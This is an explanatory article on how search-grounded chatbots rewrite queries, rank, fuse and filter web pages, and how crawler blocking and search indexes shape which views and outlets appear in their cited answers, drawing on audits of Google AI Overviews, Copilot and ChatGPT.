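# How source selection in search-grounded chatbot answers decides which views appear

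## How does a chatbot get from a question to a cited answer?

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot that answers a question by looking up documents, usually web pages, and writing its answer from them, with links to the sources. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft Copilot can all do this. On most contested subjects, the web has far more pages than any assistant could read, and the answer comes from a handful of them. If none of those pages contains a particular view, that view can appear in the answer only if the model learned it in training.

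Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds text relevant to a question and adds it to a language model's input before the model writes an answer. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes systems that already did this using a search engine, typically a commercial one such as Bing.

A language model with no search tool writes from its training alone, so any reference it gives comes from memory, and it has no information on events after its training ended. A search engine supplies fresh pages, but the user has to read them. According to *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (2024), a search engine lists ranked results for the user to inspect and judge, while a retrieval-augmented system turns the retrieved evidence directly into assertions. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the same 11,000 real Google queries through a model alone,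 search-grounded assistants and ordinary Google Search. Google's page of links nearly always held nine or ten results, while GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cited a median of three sources when it had a search tool. A Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues quote found that users clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

### One question, stage by stage

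Suppose someone types "Do minimum wage increases kill jobs?" Economists have argued over this for decades. Three of their answers are that increases substantially reduce employment, that they barely reduce it, and that the effect depends on how high the new minimum is relative to local wages.

The assistant may not search at all. Google says its Gemini model analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, gives more explicit criteria. Claude searches for recent events, current prices and facts about organisations that might have changed, and it answers directly on established facts, mathematics and science fundamentals. The minimum wage question fits neither list well, since it is hardly news or settled fact. If the model treats it as stable knowledge, it answers without searching, and all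 three positions have to come from its training.

Chatbots in search mode often skipped the search in early 2025. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers that search-mode models gave to users of a model-comparison site in March and April of that year. The logs showed no page visit for 24% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34% of those from Gemini. Current models may behave differently, since OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, lists July 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4o search models. The guide also describes a setting that lets developers require a search.

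If the assistant does search, it rarely sends the user's own words. Microsoft Copilot, according to Microsoft, generates a short Bing query from the prompt. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher typed neither "immunotherapy" nor a year. This is called query rewriting, and on a disputed question it can skew the results toward one side. "Minimum wage job losses study" and "minimum wage employment effects evidence" are both fair versions of a question about whether minimum wages reduce employment, but the first favours pages about losses. Saved memories can also change the query. OpenAI gives the harmless example of a vegan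 user whose restaurant search gains the word "vegan", but its description doesn't limit the practice to restaurants.

The query then goes to a search index, a stored, searchable copy of web pages. Gemini uses Google's index. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as the engine that may receive queries from business and university customers. The search cannot return a page outside the index, and some publishers deliberately keep their pages out. The pages it returns form the candidate pool.

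The next step is filtering. An operator can restrict the pool to certain websites or exclude others, but filters can also work on the text itself. In recent versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs a short program that filters the search results before they reach its context window, the text a model can process at once. This saves computation on irrelevant material, but on a disputed question it could also remove relevant evidence. For example, a program that keeps only passages with the words "job losses" would discard a study that found shorter working hours instead.

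Some systems then rerank the surviving pages, scoring them a second time and passing only the top few to the model. A page just below the cutoff is as unavailable to the model as one that was never indexed. Outsiders know little about this stage in commercial products. OpenAI refers to "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information, and Strauss and colleagues complain that the large vendors reveal little about how they choose and take in web content.

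A language model reads a page by taking its text as input, and it may not get the whole page. OpenAI lists separate actions for running a search, opening a page and finding text within it, so a page can appear in search results without the model ever opening it. OpenAI also caps the web search context at 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), even for models with more room, and developers can ask for less. A long review of minimum wage research might state its main finding in the abstract and put the qualification about very large increases forty pages later. An assistant that took in only the opening would miss that qualification, and with it the third position.

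As it writes, the model combines the text it has read with what it learned in training. If only one page out of five defends a view, the answer may reduce that view to a subordinate clause or omit it. The answer can also lose expressions of doubt. In tests by Huang and colleagues, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search and 1.5% with it. The queries were mostly ordinary look-ups from around 2018, so the drop may be different on contested subjects. Huang and colleagues do not claim to know its cause.

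Finally, the assistant attaches links. Google returns a record that matches each segment of the answer to one or more web sources. Anthropic's citations include the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. If a page informed a sentence but received no link, its content stays in the answer but the reader can't see that the page was used.

Newer systems repeat this sequence. Anthropic says Claude typically makes one to three searches for a single fact and can make ten or more for a comparison. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 Astra model for questions that need several sources because it can refine its searches as it goes through results. A later search may therefore find a position that the first query missed, if something in the first set of pages points to it.

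### Retrieved, read, cited, used

This process produces four sets of pages. Retrieved pages are those the search returned. Read pages are those whose text, in full or in part, entered the model's input. Cited pages are those linked in the answer. The fourth set is the pages whose content shaped the answer, which may differ from the cited pages. Studies of an answer's "sources" do not always make clear which set they counted.

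The gap between the pages a chatbot visits and the pages it cites can be wide. In the answers that Strauss and colleagues examined, Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited five, while Gemini visited four and cited none. For GPT-4o both medians were two, but Strauss and colleagues doubt that it visited so few. About 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its search log, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI trimmed the log to little more than the pages the answer cited.

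Providers now offer fuller records than the citations in an answer. OpenAI provides a "sources" list that is often longer than the list of citations, and xAI's *Citations* also distinguishes everything the search agent encountered from the links in the text. Neither list establishes what the model read. OpenAI describes its list both as the URLs retrieved in a search and as the URLs the model consulted, but these differ whenever the model doesn't open a result.

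The pages that shaped an answer are the hardest to identify, because no log records them. Huang and colleagues estimated each cited page's influence by source coverage, which is how much of the answer's content the page supports. They split each answer into single factual statements, used a second language model to judge whether any passage of a cited page supported each statement, and averaged the results for each page. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, sometimes cited Reddit and other forums, but those pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited beside them. A reader who saw Reddit among the links would have overestimated its part in the answer. However, a statement that a page supports may still have come from the model's training or another page, and the measure excludes pages that were not cited.

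### An outlet's leaning and a page's position

Audits of political balance usually score the outlet. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, takes the scores from a dataset that links more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registrations. An outlet shared mainly by Democrats scores close to −1, and one shared mainly by Republicans scores close to +1. Yang gives every article on a website the same score, and counts scores below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

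Someone who asks about the minimum wage wants to know which of the rival answers each page supports, and an outlet's leaning score doesn't show that. An assistant could cite a left-leaning newspaper, a news agency and a right-leaning business daily that all report the same government estimate of job losses. Those sources are balanced by leaning but present only one position. Two opinion pieces from a single newspaper could present opposing positions without any variety in leaning. The scores also leave out most of what assistants cite, because they cover only news outlets, which received 9% of the 366,087 citations in Yang's data from March to May 2025. Huang and colleagues did not measure ideological skew, but they suggest audits of politically charged queries in which researchers label each source's stance.

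A complete answer can be defined by the positions it includes. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a response Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. They warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage (the share of the views people hold that the answer includes) with validity (the share of the answer's views that people hold).

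### How often three pages miss a view

An answer that cites only a few pages can miss a view even when the selection is unbiased. If 20% of the relevant pages hold a position and the assistant draws pages independently and at random, each draw has a 0.8 probability of missing that position. The probability that every cited page misses it is 0.8³, or 51%, with three pages and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, with ten. It takes fourteen pages to bring the probability below 5%.

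| Share of relevant pages that hold the position | Missed by 3 pages | Missed by 5 pages | Missed by 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 22% | 8% | 1% |

Covering every position is even harder. If the three minimum wage positions had 40%, 40% and 20% of the pages, and each page argued for just one of them, three random pages would include all three positions 19% of the time. Ten pages would include all three 88% of the time.

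In practice, pages are not selected independently. Pages that share the query's wording rise together in the results, so a search for "minimum wage job losses" could easily put three pages from one side at the top. News sites also reprint the same agency story. Three copies of one story count as one draw instead of three, which raises the chance of missing the 20% position from 51% to 80%. A rule that excludes a website removes all its pages at once, and if one camp publishes mostly on a few excluded sites, its position can disappear from the results too. When the assistant searches repeatedly, the later queries depend on what the earlier pages contained.

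Dependence can also help a minority position. One good review article may set out all three answers, and a system that looked for a page on each position would miss only those for which it found none. The 51% is therefore a baseline, and a real assistant can do better or worse. A view that appears on a fifth of the pages may also have more or less than a fifth of the evidence behind it. Dozens of blog posts can repeat one weak study while the best work on the question appears in a single paper, so even a proportional sample of pages would reflect how often people have published a view, which is a poor guide to how well the evidence supports it.

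## How do search queries and ranking decide which pages are considered?

In real assistants, the search terms and the ranking formula determine which pages reach the top, so the pages aren't a random sample. Either the terms or the formula can favour one position without anybody intending it.

### From one question to several searches

Query rewriting can bias search results toward one position. If an assistant answering the minimum wage question searches only for "minimum wage job losses" or only for "minimum wage no effect on employment", most of its candidate pages will probably share that query's premise. The bias can also come from the user, since someone who asks why minimum wages kill jobs has already assumed that they do, and a faithful rewrite keeps that assumption.

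Many systems also split a question into several searches. Google tells website owners that its AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search page, may run several related searches for one question, which it calls query fan-out. Silva (2026), in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*, reports that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one, so the software has more of the user's wording to work from. Splitting a question can widen the range of views if the searches make different assumptions. Three searches about teenage, restaurant and small-business job losses would cover more topics but find much the same position, because they all assume that jobs are lost.

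Small changes in wording can even affect whether a system searches. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested research systems that choose when to retrieve documents. They rewrote questions from six standard question sets to be more casual, harder to read, phrased as statements or commands, or full of spelling and grammar mistakes. Twelve people also reworded 600 of the questions twice each without changing the meaning. With QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the human rewordings reversed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases.

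On a set of questions that need several facts in sequence, QwQ's accuracy also fell, from 63.4% with the original wording to 50.6% when the questions contained spelling errors. The larger of the two models tested was generally more accurate, but no more stable.

Jang and colleagues traced part of the damage from rewording questions to the follow-up searches. One question asked whether the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* was born earlier. For the original wording, the third search was for the birth year of the *Harvest* director, and it found a relevant document. For a human rewording, the third search was "harvest 3000 years movie director", which found none. The system then added the word "korean", although the film is Ethiopian, and again found no relevant document. Across the human rewordings, the more the searches differed from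 those for the original wording, the more often they missed the documents containing the evidence.

These were factual questions with one right answer, and the systems searched a collection based on Wikipedia. Commercial assistants have stronger models and far larger indexes, so the 55% is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT or Claude would change course. But the mechanism matters more on disputed questions, because the result is harder to catch. Someone can check a wrong birth year for a film director, but if a system drifts toward one side's studies of the minimum wage, its answer may contain no false statements.

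### Matching words and matching meanings

The older way to rank pages is to count words. BM25, the keyword method that Jang and colleagues used, adds up a score for each query word on a page. Rare words count for more than common ones, and repetition helps less and less. For a page of average length, with one common choice of settings, the score for each query word is

weight × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

where f is the number of times the word appears on the page. One appearance gives the full weight, three give 1.57 times the weight, and no number of appearances can reach 2.2 times. The weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

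In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 pages about minimum wages, every page contains "minimum" and "wage", so those words have almost no effect on the ranking. "Losses" appears on 100 pages and has a weight of 2.30. "Job" and "effects" each appear on 500 pages (weight 0.69), and "employment" appears on 600 (0.51). Two pages then score as follows.

| Query words on the page | Score for "minimum wage job losses" | Score for "minimum wage employment effects" |
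|---|---|---|
| "job" 3 times, "losses" 3 times, "employment" once | 4.70 | 0.51 |
| "employment" 10 times, "effects" 3 times, "job" once | 0.69 | 2.09 |

The order of the two pages reverses. But keyword ranking does not detect what a page argues. An article explaining why minimum wages do *not* cause job losses would repeat the words "job losses" and could rank beside the articles it disputes. A query's wording therefore favours pages that share its vocabulary, and it favours a position only to the extent that the two sides use different words. Their wording does differ somewhat in the minimum wage debate. Economists who think employers have enough market power to absorb a higher minimum may write about "monopsony", a word few users would type. A narrowly worded query can also lead to a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that poor ones rank high.

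Embedding-based ranking is meant to reduce this dependence on exact words. A model converts the query and each page, or each passage of a page, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The search engine then ranks pages by how closely their embeddings match the query's, often measured by cosine similarity. A search for "job losses" can find a paper that uses only the term "disemployment".

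Embedding models, which compare texts by meaning, still mostly match them by subject. They may place "minimum wages reduce employment" and "minimum wages do not reduce employment" close together, because both concern the same thing in nearly the same words. A one-sided query may therefore also retrieve opposing views, which could help a minority position. But embedding-based search does not make results stable across rewordings. When Jang and colleagues replaced BM25 with Contriever, an embedding-based retriever, QwQ's accuracy on the multi-step questions still fell from 59.2% with the original wording to 43.4% with the human rewordings.

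### Merging the lists

A system that runs several searches, or ranks one search by both keywords and embeddings, ends up with several lists. It cannot simply add the scores, because a BM25 score of 4.7 and a cosine of 0.8 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher introduced it in 2009, and they chose the constant 60 after a pilot test. A page's score is the sum, over every list that contains it, of

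1 / (60 + rank)

A page ranked 10th in two lists scores 1/70 + 1/70, or 0.029. It ranks above a page that is first in one list and missing from the other, which scores 1/61, or 0.016. Even a page ranked 61st in both lists would rank above that page, by 0.0165 to 0.0164.

Suppose an assistant splits the minimum wage question into searches on job losses, employment effects and low-wage regions.

| Page | Job losses | Employment effects | Low-wage regions | Fused score |
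|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explainer | 8th | 6th | 9th | 0.044 |
| News report | 10th | 10th | not found | 0.029 |
| Study of job losses | 1st | not found | not found | 0.016 |
| Study of low-wage regions | not found | not found | 1st | 0.016 |

Pages that match every phrasing rank above a specialised page, even if the specialised page is the best result for its own search. With lists of ten results and no more than seven searches, a page that appears in more lists always ranks above one that appears in fewer, regardless of their positions in those lists. If the model reads only two pages in this example, the study of low-wage regions is left out, and with it the view that the effect depends on local pay.

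This follows from the constant, 60. Without it, the page ranked 10th in two lists would score 0.2 and the page ranked first in one list would score 1. A large constant limits the effect of a single bad list whose top result is irrelevant, which is sensible when the lists come from different attempts at the same search. But when they come from searches on different sides of a question, a page that appears in only one list may be what the assistant needs. Fusion can also help produce a full answer, since a general explainer that matches every phrasing is more likely than a narrow study to set out all the positions.

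The documentation for Microsoft's Azure AI Search and for Elasticsearch, a search engine that many companies run on their own data, describes reciprocal rank fusion. OpenAI's developer reference describes it for searches of files that developers have uploaded. These documents don't show how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Claude merge web results. Most assistants don't publish how they rank results, so the effect of fusion on their answers is inferred from its arithmetic.

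### Borrowed indexes

Most assistants depend on a search engine built for people. Copilot uses Bing, ChatGPT may also send queries to Bing, and Gemini uses Google's index. Anthropic added Brave Search, a smaller independent engine, to its published list of data processors in March 2025. Perplexity says it runs its own index.

An assistant that uses a search engine's index also inherits much of its ranking. Google lists relevance, quality, usability and context among its criteria, as Poudel and Weninger (2026) note in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*. Microsoft's guidelines for website owners add freshness, user engagement, location and page loading time for Bing. Several of these criteria are unrelated to the strength of an argument. For example, freshness and loading time put a careful eight-year-old review of the evidence on a slow university website at a disadvantage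 to a recent news story on a fast one. Assistants can rerank only the pages that the engine returns.

Search engines differ noticeably in the outlets they return. Poudel and Weninger compared the news tabs of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo using a measure that runs from 0, for identical rankings of sources, to 1. Google differed from Bing by 0.59 and from DuckDuckGo by 0.58, while Bing and DuckDuckGo differed by only 0.31. DuckDuckGo has long taken most of its ordinary web links from Bing. The outlet that most separated Bing from Google was MSN, which Microsoft owns along with Bing. In tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's search tool shared only about a quarter of its 100 most-cited domains with Google Search.

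Search products can draw on different pages even when they share an index. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Grossman and colleagues of 11,500 queries in three Google products, Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The average overlap between their sources was below 0.2 on the Jaccard scale, which divides the number of sources two lists share by the number of distinct sources across both. Two lists of ten sources with a score of 0.2 would share about three.

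### Google's overviews and the links below them

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of an AI summary with the results displayed beside it. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending queries into Google from a data centre in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that search history could not affect the results. Google produced an overview for 7,583 of the queries. The researchers saved every overview, the pages it cited and every link on the first page of results.

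On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in a Google overview appeared nowhere on the first page of results, although Google describes its overviews as backed up by top web results. Only 48.0% of the cited domains were among the first ten links, and 31.5% were among the first five. Each page had about 32 links by Xu and colleagues' count, because Google now surrounds its ordinary results with videos, social media posts and other boxes.

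Social media and other user-generated platforms made up 14% of the overviews' citations, compared with half of the first-page links. The overviews' sources also averaged higher than the first page (0.73 against 0.61) on a 0-to-1 scale that combines expert and crowd ratings of news domains. But in paired comparisons, the first three links scored slightly higher than the overview (0.753 against 0.736). Citing credible sources also did not guarantee that a claim was supported. Of the 98,020 factual claims the researchers checked, 11% lacked support in the cited pages or conflicted with them.

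Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews by a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. If Google issues several related searches for each query, an overview can cite a page that ranks first for one of those searches and thirtieth for the user's own query. The cited domains could then be missing from the first page even if the ranking algorithm were the same. The 29.8% figure covers only the first page of results, and it is weak evidence about politics because more than half of the overviews were about sports or entertainment and only 162 were about politics.

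Whatever the cause, the links below the overview do not reliably show the pool of pages it drew on, so they are a poor way for readers to check which views it left out.

### When Google writes a summary at all

Wording also affects whether a user gets a synthesised answer or only a list. In the same data, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions produced an overview, against 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84.3% for queries beginning with "how". Among non-questions, it was 9.9% for single words and 38.7% for queries of six words or more. Two people with the same interest could therefore get quite different kinds of results page if one searched for "minimum wage jobs" and the other for "How does the minimum wage affect jobs?"

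Overviews also appeared more often for science queries (39.9%) than for political ones (7.5%). Google says it suppresses overviews on sensitive topics, but it does not publish the criteria.

Other audits found overviews on political subjects far more often. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral researcher in Australia, analysed more than 17,000 result pages from April to June 2025, covering political issues, elections, politicians and political news. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly half contained an overview, although Google had suggested that it would limit the feature for hard news. Summaries on political issues were longer and more structured than those on political news, and often had no prominent links beside the text. Some searches, most often about political figures, returned only a notice that no overview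 was available, without giving a reason.

In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation, sent Google nearly 4,500 queries about three German state elections through an interface that Google provides to researchers, as *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* reports. According to taz's *KI und Demokratie*, 39% of election queries produced an AI-generated overview, compared with 65% of non-political ones. Queries about opinion polls never produced one. The rate for queries about candidates was often 40 to 50%, but the name of Eva von Angern, the Left party's lead candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, never produced an overview. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* reports a rate of 43% in a study by AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich of a Swiss popular initiative to cap the country's population at ten million.

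| Audit | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | The same, questions only | 64.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 real Google queries on 11 topics | 57.8% |
| ADM+S Centre | Australian politics and news, April–June 2025 | Nearly half |
| taz | German state elections, July 2026 | 39% |
| Swissinfo | Swiss population initiative | 43% |

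Much of the difference between these figures comes from the query sets. Trending searches are mostly short strings, such as the name of a team, whereas the other researchers built their sets around information needs. The 13.7% is therefore not a good estimate of the chance that a person with a question about politics will see an AI summary.

Google sometimes appears to prepare an overview and then withhold it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports overviews that were in the results page's code but not visible to the user. Location can also affect whether Google gives an answer. In October 2026, Google's AI Mode did not answer when users in the United States asked who won the 2020 presidential election. Molloy (2026) reports in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that reporters who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada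 got direct answers, and that Google called the refusal a technical gap.

Withholding a summary does not necessarily narrow the range of views. A person who gets 32 links instead of a paragraph based on eight sources may well have access to more positions, but has to read more to find them.

### A politician's name in the query

Poudel and Weninger tested how a political cue in a query affects the results. They searched for 57 contentious topics from ProCon.org, a non-partisan debate site, entering each topic alone, as "Trump on" the topic and as "Biden on" the topic. They collected the results from the three news tabs within ten hours in late September 2024, during the presidential campaign, and analysed the top 20. They took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

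On all three engines, the Trump queries returned outlets further to the left than the neutral queries did, while the Biden queries did not differ significantly from the neutral ones. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be counterbalancing the query, or that left-leaning outlets may publish more about Trump. The second explanation seems more likely because it doesn't assume a hidden adjustment, but their data cannot show which is correct.

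Including Biden's or Trump's name in the query also changed the kind of story returned. Headlines about the issue itself made up 58% of results for neutral queries, 39% for Biden queries and 36% for Trump queries. The share about political tactics and contests rose from 10% for neutral queries to 21% for Biden and 23% for Trump. GPT-4 assigned these labels, and human coders agreed with one another only modestly on the same task, so the percentages are imprecise. The direction of the shift is still plausible, with a search for "Trump on abortion" returning more coverage of the political fight and less about abortion.

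This test is narrower than the paper's labels of "left-leaning" and "right-leaning" queries suggest. Trump's critics and supporters can both type his name, and neither version of the query contains a position on the topic. To learn how loaded wording affects the positions found in the pages an assistant receives, researchers would have to submit pairs like "minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage no effect on employment", then label the position in each returned page.

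### The language of the question

Changing a query's language affects the results more than rewording it does, because it can alter which part of the web matches at all. It can also determine whether a summary appears. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) tested about 500 Chinese and 500 English queries on both Google and Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Google produced summaries for 97.6% of the Chinese queries and 97.0% of the English ones. Baidu produced them for 82.0% of the Chinese queries and only 4.0% of the English ones.

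An assistant may answer in the user's language but draw on sources from other countries. Cornelia Brantner, Michael Karlsson and Joanne Kuai asked Microsoft Copilot for political news about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese, German and Swedish. According to Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025), Copilot favoured professional journalism but relied disproportionately on British and American outlets, such as the BBC and *The Economist*, whatever the language. Almost 40% of its citations to professional news media were misattributed, contained factual errors, or both.

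Copilot may have relied on English sources because it translated the question into an English query, or because Bing ranked English pages above local ones. An audit of citations cannot show which happened, and Microsoft has replaced the models behind Copilot since then. Either way, Swedish readers of a Swedish answer about Taiwan's election got the aspects that British and American editors had considered worth covering.

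Brantner and colleagues sent every prompt from a Swedish internet address, but none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets appeared in the answers, even though they had covered the election. Copilot instead cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations. The researchers attribute the gap to the publishers' decision to block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and no query could have retrieved those articles.

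## Why can an assistant read some publishers and not others?

The Swedish news outlets missing from Copilot's answers had blocked AI crawlers. Any publisher can block crawlers, charge them for access, or let them in for free. Publishers mostly choose for commercial and legal reasons, but their choice also affects which reporting and arguments an assistant can find.

### How a site refuses a crawler

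Most news sites state their terms in robots.txt, a text file at the root of the website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. A newspaper's file might include these lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the slash stands for the whole site. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search. This newspaper blocks GPTBot but not OAI-SearchBot, so it has refused training while still letting its articles appear in search answers. ChatGPT uses a third name, ChatGPT-User, when it visits a particular page to answer a user's question. A publisher that blocks only OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User can drop out of live answers and still have its articles end up in the training data.

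Google's equivalent, Google-Extended, is a setting rather than a separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler fetches the page either way, and the setting limits what Google may do with the text. It covers training Gemini models and, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, grounding in the Gemini app, which means using retrieved pages to write an answer. A publisher that uses the setting to stay out of Gemini's training data may therefore also lose its place in Gemini's answers.

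Robots.txt is only a request that crawlers can ignore, so some sites also refuse to serve pages to crawlers they recognise by name. This active blocking does not work on a crawler that gives a false name. It can also remove a site from ordinary search, because a company may use one crawler for several purposes.

Even when a subscription newspaper allows a crawler to visit, its paywall may limit the crawler to the headline and the first paragraph. An assistant answering the minimum wage question might then learn that a new study found job losses, but not that the losses were confined to low-wage regions.

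### Reputable sites block more often

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites for 63 AI-related crawler names. They took both lists of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, the ratings organisation whose leaning labels Poudel and Weninger used. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

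The gap grew quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler. By January 2024, half did. The share of misinformation sites that barred one rose from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. Publishers also responded to particular companies. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access blocked it completely.

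The 60% figure covers sites that bar any AI crawler, including those that only gather training data. For live answers, the rate for ChatGPT-User is more informative. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites barred it, while each AI crawler was barred by fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. If an assistant obeyed the ChatGPT-User rules and treated sites without a robots.txt file as open, it could read about 1,860 of the 3,299 working reputable sites and at least 647 of the 672 misinformation sites. By this rough estimate, misinformation sites make up 17% of the combined list but about 26% of the sites the assistant could read.

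That figure counts websites, not search results. If a search engine ranks reputable pages far above the rest, the remaining 1,860 sites may still fill the top ten results on most subjects. The danger is greater on subjects that few reputable outlets cover, where two or three refusals could leave a data void.

Misinformation sites have more open robots.txt files than reputable sites, but the two groups differ much less in active blocking, where a site's server refuses a bot's request. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage several times, changing only the name their software gave. Under the name ClaudeBot, requests were refused by 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, another name associated with Anthropic, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names, only one had matching rules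 in its robots.txt file. Some of these sites may use a security service that blocks bots even though the owner has no policy on AI.

Popularity may also explain some of the difference. Four of the 14 accessible misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the whole group. The researchers argue that popularity alone cannot explain the gap, because the two groups clearly differ among less popular sites.

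Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed the files or what any model trained on. Their study also does not show that blocking favours one side of a dispute. Its reputable group combines pro-science outlets with those rated least biased, left-centre or right-centre, and the researchers do not report blocking rates by political leaning or by position on an issue.

Blocking changes the balance of views only if it removes a larger share of the pages for some views than for others. In the earlier example, 20% of the relevant pages express a view, and three random pages all omit it 51% of the time. If blocking removes half the pages for every view, the 51% barely changes. If it removes half the pages that express this view and none of the others, the view's share falls to 11%, and three random pages all omit it 70% of the time. That could happen when most of the work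 on a question comes from the economics desk of one newspaper that blocks crawlers.

### The BBC disappears from two tools out of four

A British test shows how much access can matter for a single outlet. In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport, and Google produced an overview for 61 of them. The researchers analysed more than 2,500 links.

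The BBC, the UK's most popular and most trusted news outlet, did not appear in any of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it was the top news source in AI Overviews and on Perplexity.

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the percentage of answers that cited an outlet. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports a second set of IPPR percentages, the outlet's share of all links to news publishers.

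| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of answers | Share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

An outlet's share of answers can differ from its share of news links because one answer can link to several publishers. If an answer links to one Guardian article and three articles from other publishers, the Guardian counts as cited in that answer but receives only a quarter of its news links. The Guardian's high share of ChatGPT's answers and low share of its links therefore suggest that ChatGPT spread its news links over more outlets. Even if ChatGPT never cited two Guardian articles in one answer, it must have given about 215 news links (58 divided by 0.27), or roughly two per query. The same calculation gives a minimum of 143 for Gemini and 78 for AI Overviews,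 which cited the Guardian in 32 of 61 answers (52.5%). Share of answers is the better guide to how often readers encounter an outlet, and share of links is the better guide to how much competition it has when they do.

The four link shares average 34%. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen (2026) uses the IPPR data to calculate a standard index of market concentration.

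IPPR's headline, that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC, is accurate but easy to misread. GB News, a right-leaning broadcaster, appeared in 3% of ChatGPT's answers, and it ranked above the BBC only because the BBC appeared in none. The *Telegraph* appeared in 4%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none.

Access rules explain the BBC's results better than any judgement of its quality. The BBC uses robots.txt to keep out AI companies' crawlers. At the time of the test, a publisher could withdraw from Gemini, Google's chatbot, without affecting its place in Google Search, but it could not do the same with AI Overviews. Google therefore cited the BBC, the country's largest news source, in more than half of its overviews but never in Gemini's answers to the same queries in the same weeks.

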